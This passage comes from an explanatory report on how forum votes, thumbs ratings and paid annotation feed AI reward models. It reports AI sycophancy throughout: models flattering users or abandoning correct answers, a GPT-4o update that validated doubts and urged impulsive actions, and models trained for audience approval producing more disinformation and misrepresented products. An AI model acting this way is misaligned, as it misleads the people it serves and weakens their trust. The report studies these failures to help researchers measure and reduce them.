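They also warn about herding, which the time rule does not remove, because a late comment is as likely as an early one to get a first up-vote by chance. Suppose the earlier comment, A, had scored 26 and the later one, B, had scored 24. The rule would drop the pair because A leads. Muchnik and colleagues found that one fake up-vote raised scores by 25% on average. A boost of that size would take B to 30, and the dataset would then record B as preferred. Stanford's researchers suggest training only on pairs in which one score is at least double the other.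 This would give some protection against a typical boost, but not against a comment that reached the top because of an early vote.

The creators say it is unclear whether herding shifts a person's preference temporarily or permanently. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of at least a temporary shift. In the study, 2,159 people judged dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole and rated their confidence. Some then learned what share of the forum had disagreed with them, without seeing any arguments, and everyone answered again. Among people who saw the forum's split, 15.9% of second answers reversed the verdict or expressed less confidence, compared with 5.3% in the control group. Of the answers not already at maximum confidence, 25.9% rose in confidence after people saw the split, compared with 8.6% in the control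 group.

These participants had no public vote to cast and no comment to reward, so the tally probably did affect their opinions, at least for a few minutes. Some may have reacted only because they felt the researchers expected it. Many of the changes could also have been only in confidence, which an upvote would not record.

Finally, the creators warn that a model trained on these labels may not predict what people would prefer if they voted independently or after conferring. Researchers could test this inexpensively by showing a few hundred of the pairs to two groups, letting one group discuss them before voting, and comparing both groups' votes with the Reddit labels.

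### Forum votes as a first stage of training

Anthropic had used forum votes before the Stanford dataset existed. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) added a stage called preference model pretraining to reduce the number of expensive human comparisons that a reward model needs. The model first learns from millions of public judgments, then from a small, purpose-made dataset. The judgments included 5.8 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments. Another 1.4 million came from Wikipedia, where editors had reverted suspected vandalism.

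Askell and colleagues scored each Stack Exchange answer by taking the base-2 logarithm of one plus its upvotes, rounding to the nearest whole number, and adding a point if the person who asked had accepted it. Unaccepted answers with 7 and 8 upvotes both score 3, so they cannot form a pair, while one with 15 upvotes scores 4. For Reddit, they treated the comment with more upvotes as the better one. They left out r/AmItheAsshole because one of their test datasets drew on it, but included forums on philosophy and relationship advice.

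The extra stage helped larger models learn more from the same number of purpose-made comparisons. It worked better when the model learned only to label one answer good and the other bad, rather than to rank them. With 500 purpose-made pairs, accuracy was about five percentage points higher with the simpler labels. Askell and colleagues think that a model trained on rankings has to unlearn some of the forum's ordering before it can learn another. If so, forum votes are useful for teaching a model a general sense of what a good answer looks like, but the forum's particular tastes hinder its later training.

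In the largest recent test, *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models trained reward models on 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange. The team first compared three sources by training the same model on 800,000 pairs from each. The table shows how often each version picked the reply that Chatbot Arena users had preferred, and how often it picked the correct reply to questions with a known answer.

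| Source of votes | Agrees with chatbot users | Picks the correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% |

Reddit votes were only slightly better than chance at predicting which chatbot replies people choose. Wang and colleagues paired comments by net votes without Stanford's time rule, so differences in exposure may have added noise. Still, a developer should not assume that approval on one site carries over to another product.

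Training on more Stack Exchange votes made the models steadily better at spotting replies with deliberate errors, and made the larger ones better at recognising correct answers. It did not make them better at predicting subjective preferences, whether those came from chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4. Part of the reason is that some of these judges like long, heavily formatted replies, while the models came to rely less on length as training went on. More votes still did not improve the predictions after the researchers controlled for length and formatting.

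Forum votes are of limited use for specifying values because they are most informative where developers have other ways to check the answer. Wang and colleagues point out that developers can now check mathematics and code automatically, and need reward models mainly for subjective matters. Votes can still help, however. The team also used its vote-trained model as the starting point for a reward model in Alibaba's own training process, and scores on the company's tests rose by about 8 points for code, 5 for creative writing and 1 for open questions.

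### Why use votes at all?

The obvious reason to use these datasets is their scale. If an annotator needed three minutes for each comparison, 15 million pairs would take 750,000 hours, or roughly 400 years of full-time work. Forums also contain questions that annotators would be unlikely to invent. For example, one person in Stanford's dataset has to take apart ten pounds of raspberries seed by seed over the weekend and wants something faster than tweezers.

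The voters may also know more than a hired rater. On r/AskHistorians, moderators expect answers to cite sources, so readers choose among answers that have already met a standard. Stack Exchange is also strictly moderated, which probably helps explain its lead in the table. When Wang and colleagues removed pairs whose labels conflicted with another reward model's scores, the Quora data improved a great deal but the Stack Exchange data only a little.

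Well-moderated expert forums provide the strongest case for using ambient signals, but they supply little of Stanford's dataset. r/AskHistorians accounts for 3,541 pairs, under 1% of the total, while the two cooking and baking forums account for a quarter. Expertise also helps most with questions that experts can answer. A physicist's vote is better evidence than other people's about tides, but not about whether a wife should tell her family whom she married.

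### Moral verdicts from r/AmItheAsshole

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collects 32,766 accounts of conflicts from r/AmItheAsshole and 626,714 verdicts on them. It counts each verdict posted in direct reply to an account and keeps the whole distribution, instead of using the forum's official label. In a sample of these verdicts, 54% blamed the other party, 30% blamed the person who posted the account, and 9% blamed nobody.

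Keeping the distribution of verdicts makes it possible to train a model to predict disagreement. When an ordinary model gives a verdict a probability of 50%, this can reflect either a prediction that half the forum would choose it or a lack of information about the forum's views. Lourie and colleagues changed the training formula so that the model reports these two kinds of uncertainty separately. A developer could use this to find divisive cases and send them to a panel. However, the median story has only eight verdicts, and commenters may have read other people's verdicts before giving their own.

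Lourie and colleagues call their work descriptive ethics, the study of what people judge to be right, and leave open which norms developers should build into a system. That distinction is easy to lose when the data is reused. Researchers at the same institute used Scruples as one of several sources for Delphi, a 2021 model that answers moral questions with short verdicts such as "it's wrong". A user who reads such a verdict cannot tell that it rests partly on what a few Reddit commenters thought in the winter of 2018–19.

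### Training a model for each community

A model trained on the pooled votes of communities that disagree may suit none of them. Kumar, Park and colleagues therefore built ComPRed (*ComPO*, 2024), a dataset of about 1.4 million pairs of comments from 187 Reddit forums on politics, gender, finance, history and science. They used Stanford's time rule, required the preferred comment to have at least twice the other's score, and took at most five pairs from a thread. They also recorded which forum each pair came from, because a comment on immigration that scores well on r/Conservative may score badly on a liberal forum.

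Reward models without information about the forum predicted the preferred comment in 63% to 66% of pairs. Adding that information raised accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points for science and 1.2 for gender, with the other subjects in between. Either the communities reward much the same things, or the model was too small to learn the differences.

The effect was clearer when Kumar and colleagues trained chatbots on the pairs and asked annotators which of two replies a given forum would upvote. Annotators chose the reply from the chatbot that had information about the forum 46.5% of the time and the other chatbot's reply 37.1% of the time. The rest were ties. On r/Conservative the gap was much wider, at 50.6% to 27.6%. But only 13% of the annotators were daily users of the forum they judged, and newcomers prepared by browsing it for five to ten minutes. Agreement among annotators was modest.

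A chatbot tuned this way could be useful to people a general model serves badly. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it could also become an echo chamber. The tuning also treats each forum's members as if they agreed, so a member of r/Conservative who dissents on immigration gets a chatbot that reflects the majority's views.

Researchers have kept using forum votes, though seldom as the only source of preference data. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compares four preference datasets chosen because researchers often use them, and Stanford's is not among them. In 2025, the Qwen team used votes for a first stage of training, and *PrefPalette* continued the work on communities, using about 6.8 million pairs from 680 forums. The 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues used forum verdicts to study people rather than to train a model.

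### Thumbs and paid annotators

Chatbot companies also collect an ambient signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Users cannot see how others rated a reply, so herding is not a problem, but the person who rates the reply is also the person who asked the question. If a chatbot told the woman who hid her marriage that she had done nothing wrong, she would be rating that reply herself, whereas the strangers who judged her on r/AmItheAsshole had nothing to gain from their verdict. OpenAI had added ratings of this kind to the training signal for the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025 because it flattered users.

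Paid annotation is neither an ambient signal nor deliberation. Annotators know they are judging replies for an AI system, and they have instructions, but they usually work alone and never hear from someone who disagrees.

| | Forum votes | Chatbot users' ratings | Paid annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Whoever reads the thread | The person who asked | Hired workers |
| Instructions | The forum's rules, at most | Few or none | Written guidelines |
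| Time per item | Whatever the reader likes | Whatever the user likes | Whatever the developer pays for |
| Sees others' votes | Usually | No | Usually not |
| Record | A running total | One person's reaction | A choice, sometimes with reasons |

Instructions to raters can be very short. Askell and colleagues typically asked people to pick the more helpful and honest of two replies. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a later Anthropic dataset for which crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful replies and then chose the less harmful of two. The dataset has 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, a kind of comparison that forum votes can hardly supply.

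More careful annotation seems to reduce superficial judgments. Wang and colleagues found that controlling for length and formatting hardly changed their results on HelpSteer2, which trained annotators labeled using detailed guidelines, but changed them a lot on votes from Chatbot Arena. In one Arena example, a user asked whether a + c must divide b + d whenever a divides b and c divides d. The voter preferred a reply with a false proof to one with a correct counterexample (2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13).

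Careful collection of preferences can remove disagreement from the data. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators rate how strongly they prefer one reply and write down why, which makes it closer to deliberation than most preference data. But if two annotators slightly prefer one reply and a third slightly prefers the other, the researchers drop the pair as too uncertain for training. That is reasonable if the third annotator made a mistake. If the question is whether a chatbot should tell a user that she is at fault, a two-to-one split may be an accurate result, and these are the cases that most need discussion.

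Selecting the workers raises a similar problem. Lourie and colleagues also paid people to say which of two actions was less ethical, such as asking a family to keep a toddler quiet in a library or putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. They vetted these workers partly by how well the workers agreed with one another. This removes people who click at random, but it may also remove people with unusual moral views.

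### Whose opinions do reward models favour?

Whatever the source of the data, a finished reward model can itself take an opinion survey. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven public reward models multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls and had them score every possible answer. Yang turned the scores into percentages and measured how close they came to the answers of 60 demographic groups:

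alignment = 1 − (distance between the two sets of percentages ÷ the largest possible distance)

If a model scores a question's two answers at 1 and 0, those scores convert to 73% and 27%. If 60% of a group chose the first answer and 40% chose the second, the model differs from the group by 13 percentage points, and its alignment with the group is 0.87. Yang averaged this alignment over 493 questions.

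The models differed considerably in how closely they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same groups well or poorly. When groups were ranked by how closely each model matched them, the average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. They also matched people with incomes below $30,000 relatively well, but matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views relatively poorly.

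This pattern does not look much like the opinions of Reddit's users, and there is little reason to attribute it to forum votes. OpenAssistant lists Stanford's dataset, along with its own data and Anthropic's, in the training data for one of the seven models, but models trained on different data produced similar rankings. Part of the pattern may come from the measure. If a reward model gives every answer nearly the same score, its percentages will be nearly equal and will resemble those of any evenly divided group. Comparing the groups with a dummy model that scores all answers equally would show how much of the ranking this effect explains.

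Yang also tried telling the models whom to represent, for example by asking them to answer as a woman would. This had little effect, and most models matched a group better without the instruction. A developer who finds that a reward model neglects some group probably cannot fix this with an instruction in the prompt, and would have to revisit the data and who supplied it.

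## What training does to a distorted preference signal

A reward model that slightly overrates flattery has no effect on users until a developer trains a chatbot on its scores. Training can then turn the reward model's slight preference into a habit in the chatbot. The habit's strength depends on how hard the developer optimises and how often the chatbot flattered people before this training.

### How a small gap in reward grows

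Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the usual goal of the last step of training. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The chatbot should earn a high reward without drifting far from the base model, meaning the model as it was before this step. Training therefore maximises:

average reward − (1/β) × drift

Drift is the average of log(trained probability ÷ base probability) over the trained model's replies. A larger β reduces the penalty on drift, so β measures how strongly the developer optimises.

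At the best solution, r(y) − (1/β) × log(trained(y) ÷ base(y)) has the same value for every reply y. If it were higher for one reply than for another, moving a little probability to the first would improve the total. Rearranging gives the trained model:

trained(y) = base(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

Training multiplies each reply's old probability by e^(βr)/Z, a weight that grows exponentially with the reply's reward r. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base model's replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

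Now let g be 1 for a reply that affirms the user and 0 for any other reply. The trained model's share of affirming replies is the base model's average of g × e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the base model's own share leaves a covariance, taken over the base model's replies:

change in share = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

Affirmation becomes more common exactly when affirming replies tend to have larger weights. The same holds for length, jargon or any other trait.

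Suppose that 30% of a base model's replies to the woman who hid her marriage affirm her, and that the reward model scores these replies 0.5 and all others 0. At β = 1, the affirming replies have a weight of e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 and the others a weight of 1, so Z is 0.7 + 0.3 × 1.65 ≈ 1.195. The share of affirming replies rises from 30% to 0.3 × 1.65 / 1.195 ≈ 41%.

| β | Weight of an affirming reply | Share of replies that affirm |
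|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 41% |
| 2 | 2.72 | 54% |
| 4 | 7.39 | 76% |
| 8 | 54.6 | 96% |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 means that annotators chose the affirming reply 62% of the time. If the base model had been evenly split between the two replies, training at β = 1 would have reproduced that 62%, and any higher β would have exaggerated it. At β = 8, the chatbot almost never gives the other reply, although annotators chose it 38% of the time.

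The starting share matters as much as the gap. A base model that affirms the woman 1% of the time would reach just 7% at β = 4. This kind of optimisation amplifies existing behaviour and cannot introduce a behaviour the model never shows.

### Where the gap comes from

Only comparisons between an affirming reply and a correcting one can create a gap in average reward between the two groups. Shapira and colleagues prove that if annotators' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, affirming replies get the higher average reward exactly when the log-odds of annotators choosing the affirming reply, averaged across these pairs, are above zero.

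The average reward predicts the effect of light training, but it can mislead a developer who trains harder. Suppose that nine in ten affirming replies are tactful, and annotators choose them over a correction 55% of the time. The tenth is fawning, and they choose it only 5% of the time. The log-odds of choosing an affirming reply average about −0.11, so the average reward favours correction. At β = 0.1, the affirming share falls very slightly, to just below 30%. At β = 4, it rises to 46%, because the model drops the fawning replies and keeps the tactful ones.

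The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement by taking factual questions and adding a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to a first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then sampled several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more replies made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and rarer on the others.

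So on most of these prompts, optimisation should make a chatbot more willing to correct people. The theory gives a condition under which preference training amplifies sycophancy, and does not predict that it always will. It also assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, which no developer has.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the gap is larger when people rate replies to their own prompts, because they may share the mistake. This would apply to thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of a chatbot's replies but not to strangers' votes on a forum. A simple test would be to have one group rate replies to their own questions and another group rate the same replies.

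They also derive the smallest correction that stops the increase, which is a penalty on affirming replies. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 cancels the gap and returns the share to its original 30%, but does not reduce it further. Applying the penalty requires software that can recognise even subtle unwarranted agreement, and a model may learn during training to evade that software.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs

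OpenAI trained on a signal of this kind for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's standard tests looked good before the release. In an A/B test, the small share of users who were given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for it. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

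OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. On Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI tentatively attributes the problem to several changes combined in the update, whereas the common retelling blames the thumbs ratings alone. The changes included better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI says that together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and likely amplified the shift. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it does so generally.

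The theory shows how diluting a signal could do this. Suppose the main reward scores affirming replies 0.3 lower than others, and thumbs feedback scores them 0.5 higher. If a developer gives thumbs feedback a quarter of the total weight, the combined reward still scores affirming replies 0.1 lower. At half the weight, it scores them 0.1 higher, and further optimisation then makes affirmation more common.

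The case shows that a signal from satisfied users can pass a company's checks and still contribute to a bad model. It doesn't show how much the reward based on thumbs ratings contributed, because OpenAI has not published a comparison in which it removed only that reward. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because its measures included thumbs ratings, so the company was partly checking the update against the same kind of signal it had trained on. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over testers' doubts even when A/B results look good.

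### Training for an audience's approval

Unlike the GPT-4o case, a laboratory experiment can isolate the effect of approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of a text based on a real product description, candidate's biography or news article. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people, who each commented on both versions and picked one. The researchers then trained the model on the version that the majority preferred and, in one variant, on the comments too.

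GPT-4o checked the output for problems before and after training. For the variant that used comments, the table gives the percentage of messages with each problem, with the relative change in brackets.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 → 1.27 (+40%) | 2.28 → 2.60 (+14%) |
| Populist election rhetoric | 26.69 → 29.87 (+12%) | 23.02 → 24.97 (+8%) |
| Election disinformation | 5.70 → 7.23 (+27%) | 5.08 → 6.41 (+26%) |
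| Posts encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60 → 1.86 (+16%) | 0.98 → 1.37 (+40%) |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 → 4.79 (+189%) | 7.78 → 5.53 (−29%) |

The abstract reports that a 7.5% engagement boost came with 188.6% more disinformation. Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. That is a real problem, but almost all of its posts still contained none. Llama's posts became more accurate. The 40% rise in misrepresented products amounts to about four more pitches in 1,024.

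Nine of the ten rates rose, so the direction is fairly consistent even though most of the changes are small. A plausible reason for the increases is that the simulated audience saw only the messages and could not check a claim against the product description or the article. A Qwen post that raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80 could therefore gain approval without risking a penalty. An audience that had read the article might have chosen differently, and giving half the simulated people the source text would test this.

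Real people shared some of the simulated audience's tastes. In a check on Llama's sales pitches, they preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This confirms that the pitches became more persuasive, but not that the false claims persuaded people.

### Preference models exaggerate quirks in their data

Distortion can also enter one step earlier, when a reward model learns from comparisons. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features of replies: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite replies, increasing one feature while changing as little else as possible. They then compared the choices of four reward models with those of human raters on 100 pairs per feature.

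The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall, and in more than half of those involving jargon or vagueness. The training data partly explain the result for jargon. When only one of two replies contained jargon, annotators had chosen that reply 54.4% of the time. A model can learn from such a slight imbalance to favor jargon as a shortcut, even in replies where it adds nothing.

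In the training data, when only one of two replies was structured with a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The models chose it in 89.5% of the test pairs, but human raters liked structure about as much as the models did in those same pairs. Comparing a model with its training data can therefore overstate how far it departs from people's tastes.

For sycophancy, the reward models favoured the flattering version about as often as people did, roughly half the time, but commercial language models acting as judges favoured it in about 75% to 85% of pairs. Replacing human annotators with language models can therefore increase the bias towards flattery. This complicates Shapira and colleagues' suggestion that developers might avoid annotators' biases by taking feedback from models that follow explicit rules.

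The rules given to an AI judge can also make a model agree when it shouldn't. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a model turn each of 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, into instructions for an AI judge. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model on each judge's scores. Models trained to promote these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained to suppress them. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. When they tested 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. A panel that asks for a "supportive" chatbot should therefore also say whether support includes disagreement.

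Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced models' disagreement with human raters from 39.4% to 32.5% by adding training pairs in which the reply with the exaggerated feature loses. Disagreement fell a great deal on vagueness and jargon but rose slightly on sycophancy, where the corrected models penalized flattery more than the raters did. That is an error only if the raters' quick choices are the right target.

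### Does preference training cause sycophancy?

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that researchers have blamed preference training without checking what models did before it. They tested three open models whose developers have released versions from each stage of training. The base model has learned only to predict text, supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example replies, and preference training follows.

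The table gives the percentage of sycophantic replies from the base model, after fine-tuning, and after preference training. The first test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. The second measures how often it sides with a user's stated opinion, where 50% is neutral. The third measures excessive validation and similar behaviour in personal advice, partly using posts in which r/AmItheAsshole had judged the poster to be at fault.

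| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.8 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Flatters when giving advice | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the advice test, fine-tuning raised it by much more. The largest increase late in training came from OLMo 3's final stage, which rewards correct answers to checkable problems and doesn't use anyone's approval. The model's sycophancy on opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

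The researchers also measured how strongly each training dataset triggered a pattern of activity inside the models that is associated with sycophancy. Fine-tuning data and preference data triggered it to a similar degree, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. Stanford's dataset of Reddit votes triggered it less than either kind.

This is strong evidence against the claim that chatbots are agreeable only because raters like agreement. It is weaker evidence that human approval has little effect. Other language models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so raters' tastes may have reached the new models through that data. The three models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

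These results fit the theory of Shapira and colleagues better than the paper's title suggests. The theory concerns how much optimisation changes a model's behaviour, whatever the starting level. If a model already affirms users 90% of the time, the reward gap of 0.5 from the earlier example raises that to only 94% at β = 1, so a rise of 4 points from 90% can reflect the same bias as a rise of 11 points from 30%. The falls in the table also fit the theory, because the reward favoured correction on most of the prompts Shapira and colleagues tested. Yang and colleagues also found that the preferred replies in all three models' preference data triggered the sycophancy pattern more than the rejected ones, which is the kind of bias the theory starts from.

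A controlled experiment shows that preference data can greatly change how sycophantic a model becomes. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often OLMo 3 gave up a correct answer after a user objected. The rate was 12% after fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. In about half of the preference pairs, a large model had written the preferred reply and a small one the rejected reply, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in as the small one. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's replies were marked as preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

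Almost none of the pairs contained a user's objection, and the researchers found no explicit example of a model giving in. The chatbot seems to have learned to resemble the preferred writer in general, so nobody could have removed the problem by reading through the pairs. In Tülu 3, whose developers drew replies from a mix of models, the rate fell slightly after preference training. These results help explain why three of the four increases that Yang and colleagues found were in OLMo 3.

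Language models wrote the replies in the preference data for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 and did much of the judging, so studies of these models are little guide to the effects of training on votes, thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, or a panel's judgments. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied human choices directly. They measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one, so a negative figure means that people tended to prefer the less agreeable one.

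| Source of judgments | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public comparison site) | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Anthropic's early data (crowdworkers) | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5% | −2.3% |

Overall, people preferred agreement only slightly, and often when the user was right. But when users made invalid moral claims, Arena's voters rewarded agreement and Community Alignment's annotators did not. This fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own questions, as Arena's voters mostly did. The datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions to raters, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters. The natural next step would be to train models on the three datasets, which the study did not do.

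Two further studies that traced sycophancy through training disagree about how base models respond to objections. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that base models already shift towards a claim in the prompt, and shift further if it comes from a professor. But when a user merely objected to an answer, base models largely kept it, while every later version gave way more often. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 30 models through 741 stages of training and found that most of them showed both behaviours before fine-tuning.

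The studies used different tests. Yao and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions and let the model answer before objecting. Huang and Cai used short moral stories, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, and wrote the model's first verdict for it. A model may defend its own answer more firmly than one written for it. Yao and colleagues also point out that a model changes its answer only if the user's influence outweighs its initial confidence. Later training tends to make models more confident, so they can change fewer answers even when they give the user's opinion just as much weight.

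Huang and Cai found that the overall amount of yielding typically changed by 11 percentage points, up or down, between the base model and the release. But which stories a model yielded on depended mainly on its later training. When predicting those stories for one version of Tülu 3, including the preference-training stage removed 85% of the remaining error, while including a different model built from the same base removed 19%. A developer can therefore change which moral questions a chatbot yields on without changing the average.

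These studies suggest that a chatbot's sycophancy has several sources, and that preference data can increase or reduce it. A developer who replaced thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with a panel's judgments would remove one source but should still expect some sycophancy.

### Values inherited from pretraining text

Ambient sentiment also enters a model during pretraining, before anyone collects preferences. The model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, where the forum threads and arguments described earlier also appear. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effects of pretraining persist even in the reward model.

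Developers usually build a reward model by modifying an existing language model. Researchers examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier study, a Gemma-based model had given its top scores to versions of "Love", and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

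In general, Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", which psychologists group under "agency". Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "friends", which psychologists group under "communion". The underlying language models differed in the same way before any preference training.

To test whether preference data could remove the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off. It remained with small datasets, and offsetting it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. But reward models built on a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs, and a large gap remained between two models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000. Those two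 were trained with a method that deliberately preserves more of the original language model, which may explain the gap between them.

Pretraining therefore determines the base probabilities in the formula for the trained model and also affects the reward that reweights them. A developer who keeps the chatbot close to its base model to guard against a faulty reward fully preserves pretraining's influence through the base probabilities.

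The experiments do not show that web users' sentiments caused the difference. Both companies train on huge collections of text, and nobody has traced "Freedom" or "Love" to particular sources. How a company selects and weights its text may matter more than what people online feel on average. The tests also relied mainly on one-word answers, and a preference for the word "Freedom" may have little influence on how a chatbot advises someone about a marriage.

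Still, 100,000 pairs is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct a model with considered judgments alone. A panel of 500 people would have to label 200 pairs each, which would take each person about ten hours at three minutes a pair, not counting briefing or discussion. But those 100,000 pairs were general-purpose preference data, and far fewer might have the same effect if they were chosen to target a particular value.

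## Attempts to get considered judgments more cheaply

A deliberative panel answers far fewer questions than training a reward model requires. America in One Room took a long weekend to cover 47 proposals. Even the two fairly small preference datasets in *Diverging Preferences* (2024) contain 10,000 and 12,000 pairs.

If organisers split 500 people into 50 groups and divided 10,000 pairs of replies among them, each group would need about 17 hours at five minutes per pair, not counting briefing or breaks. A developer could save time by sending the groups only the pairs that ordinary annotators dispute. In the smaller dataset, annotators clearly disagreed about which reply was better in about 39% of pairs. At that rate, each group would need six or seven hours. But most annotators may make the same mistakes on the undisputed pairs, such as favouring longer replies.

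Given enough time, deliberation can produce a specification that an algorithm can follow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts, patients and advocates in the United States debated how to allocate donated kidneys. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the resulting algorithm, which weighs ten variables, but the process took 20 years.

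Researchers have tried replacing the deliberating group with a chatbot, letting software mediate between people, asking annotators to reflect before they answer, and filtering online votes for agreement between opposing camps.

### A chatbot in place of a group

In DeliberationBench, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether talking to a chatbot changes people's views in the same direction as deliberation does. They took 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls in the United States, 34 of them about chatbots and the rest about subjects such as taxes, voting and energy. Each of 4,088 Americans rated the proposals on one topic, talked to one of six language models (including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4), and rated the proposals again. Three-quarters discussed the topic with the model, while the rest, a control group, talked about travel.

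The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. Participants could start with a ready-made request for the chatbot to be their "discussion partner". The conversations on policy lasted ten minutes on average.

About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Average opinion also tended to move in the same direction as in the polls. This association was statistically significant for both the political proposals and the chatbot proposals, and absent among people who had talked about travel. Unlike the polls, however, the conversations did not bring people's views closer together. The table shows changes in points on a 0-to-10 scale.

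| Measure | Deliberative polls | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of views (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.11 (political), +0.10 (chatbots) |
| Distance between the parties' averages | −0.31 | +0.03 |

The increase in spread is weak evidence of harm, because it was not significantly larger than in the control group. The change in the distance between the parties was indistinguishable from zero. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the difference from the polls, since chatbots are more likely than political opponents to tell users what they want to hear. They did not test this, but researchers could do so by instructing some of the chatbots to press the best opposing argument.

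A chatbot may work mainly as an interactive briefing booklet. It can present the standard arguments, which would explain why average opinion moves in the same direction as in a deliberative poll. But it does not replace talking with a stranger who holds the opposite view for a personal reason.

A ten-minute chatbot conversation costs a developer far less than a weekend panel. The obvious risk is a conflict of interest, because the company's own model would be briefing people on how it should behave. The control group shows that chatting alone did not cause the shifts in opinion, but it does not show that the models presented the case against chatbots fairly. All six models influenced opinion similarly, although participants found some much more accurate and enjoyable than others. This could mean that the models have no slant or that they all have the same one.

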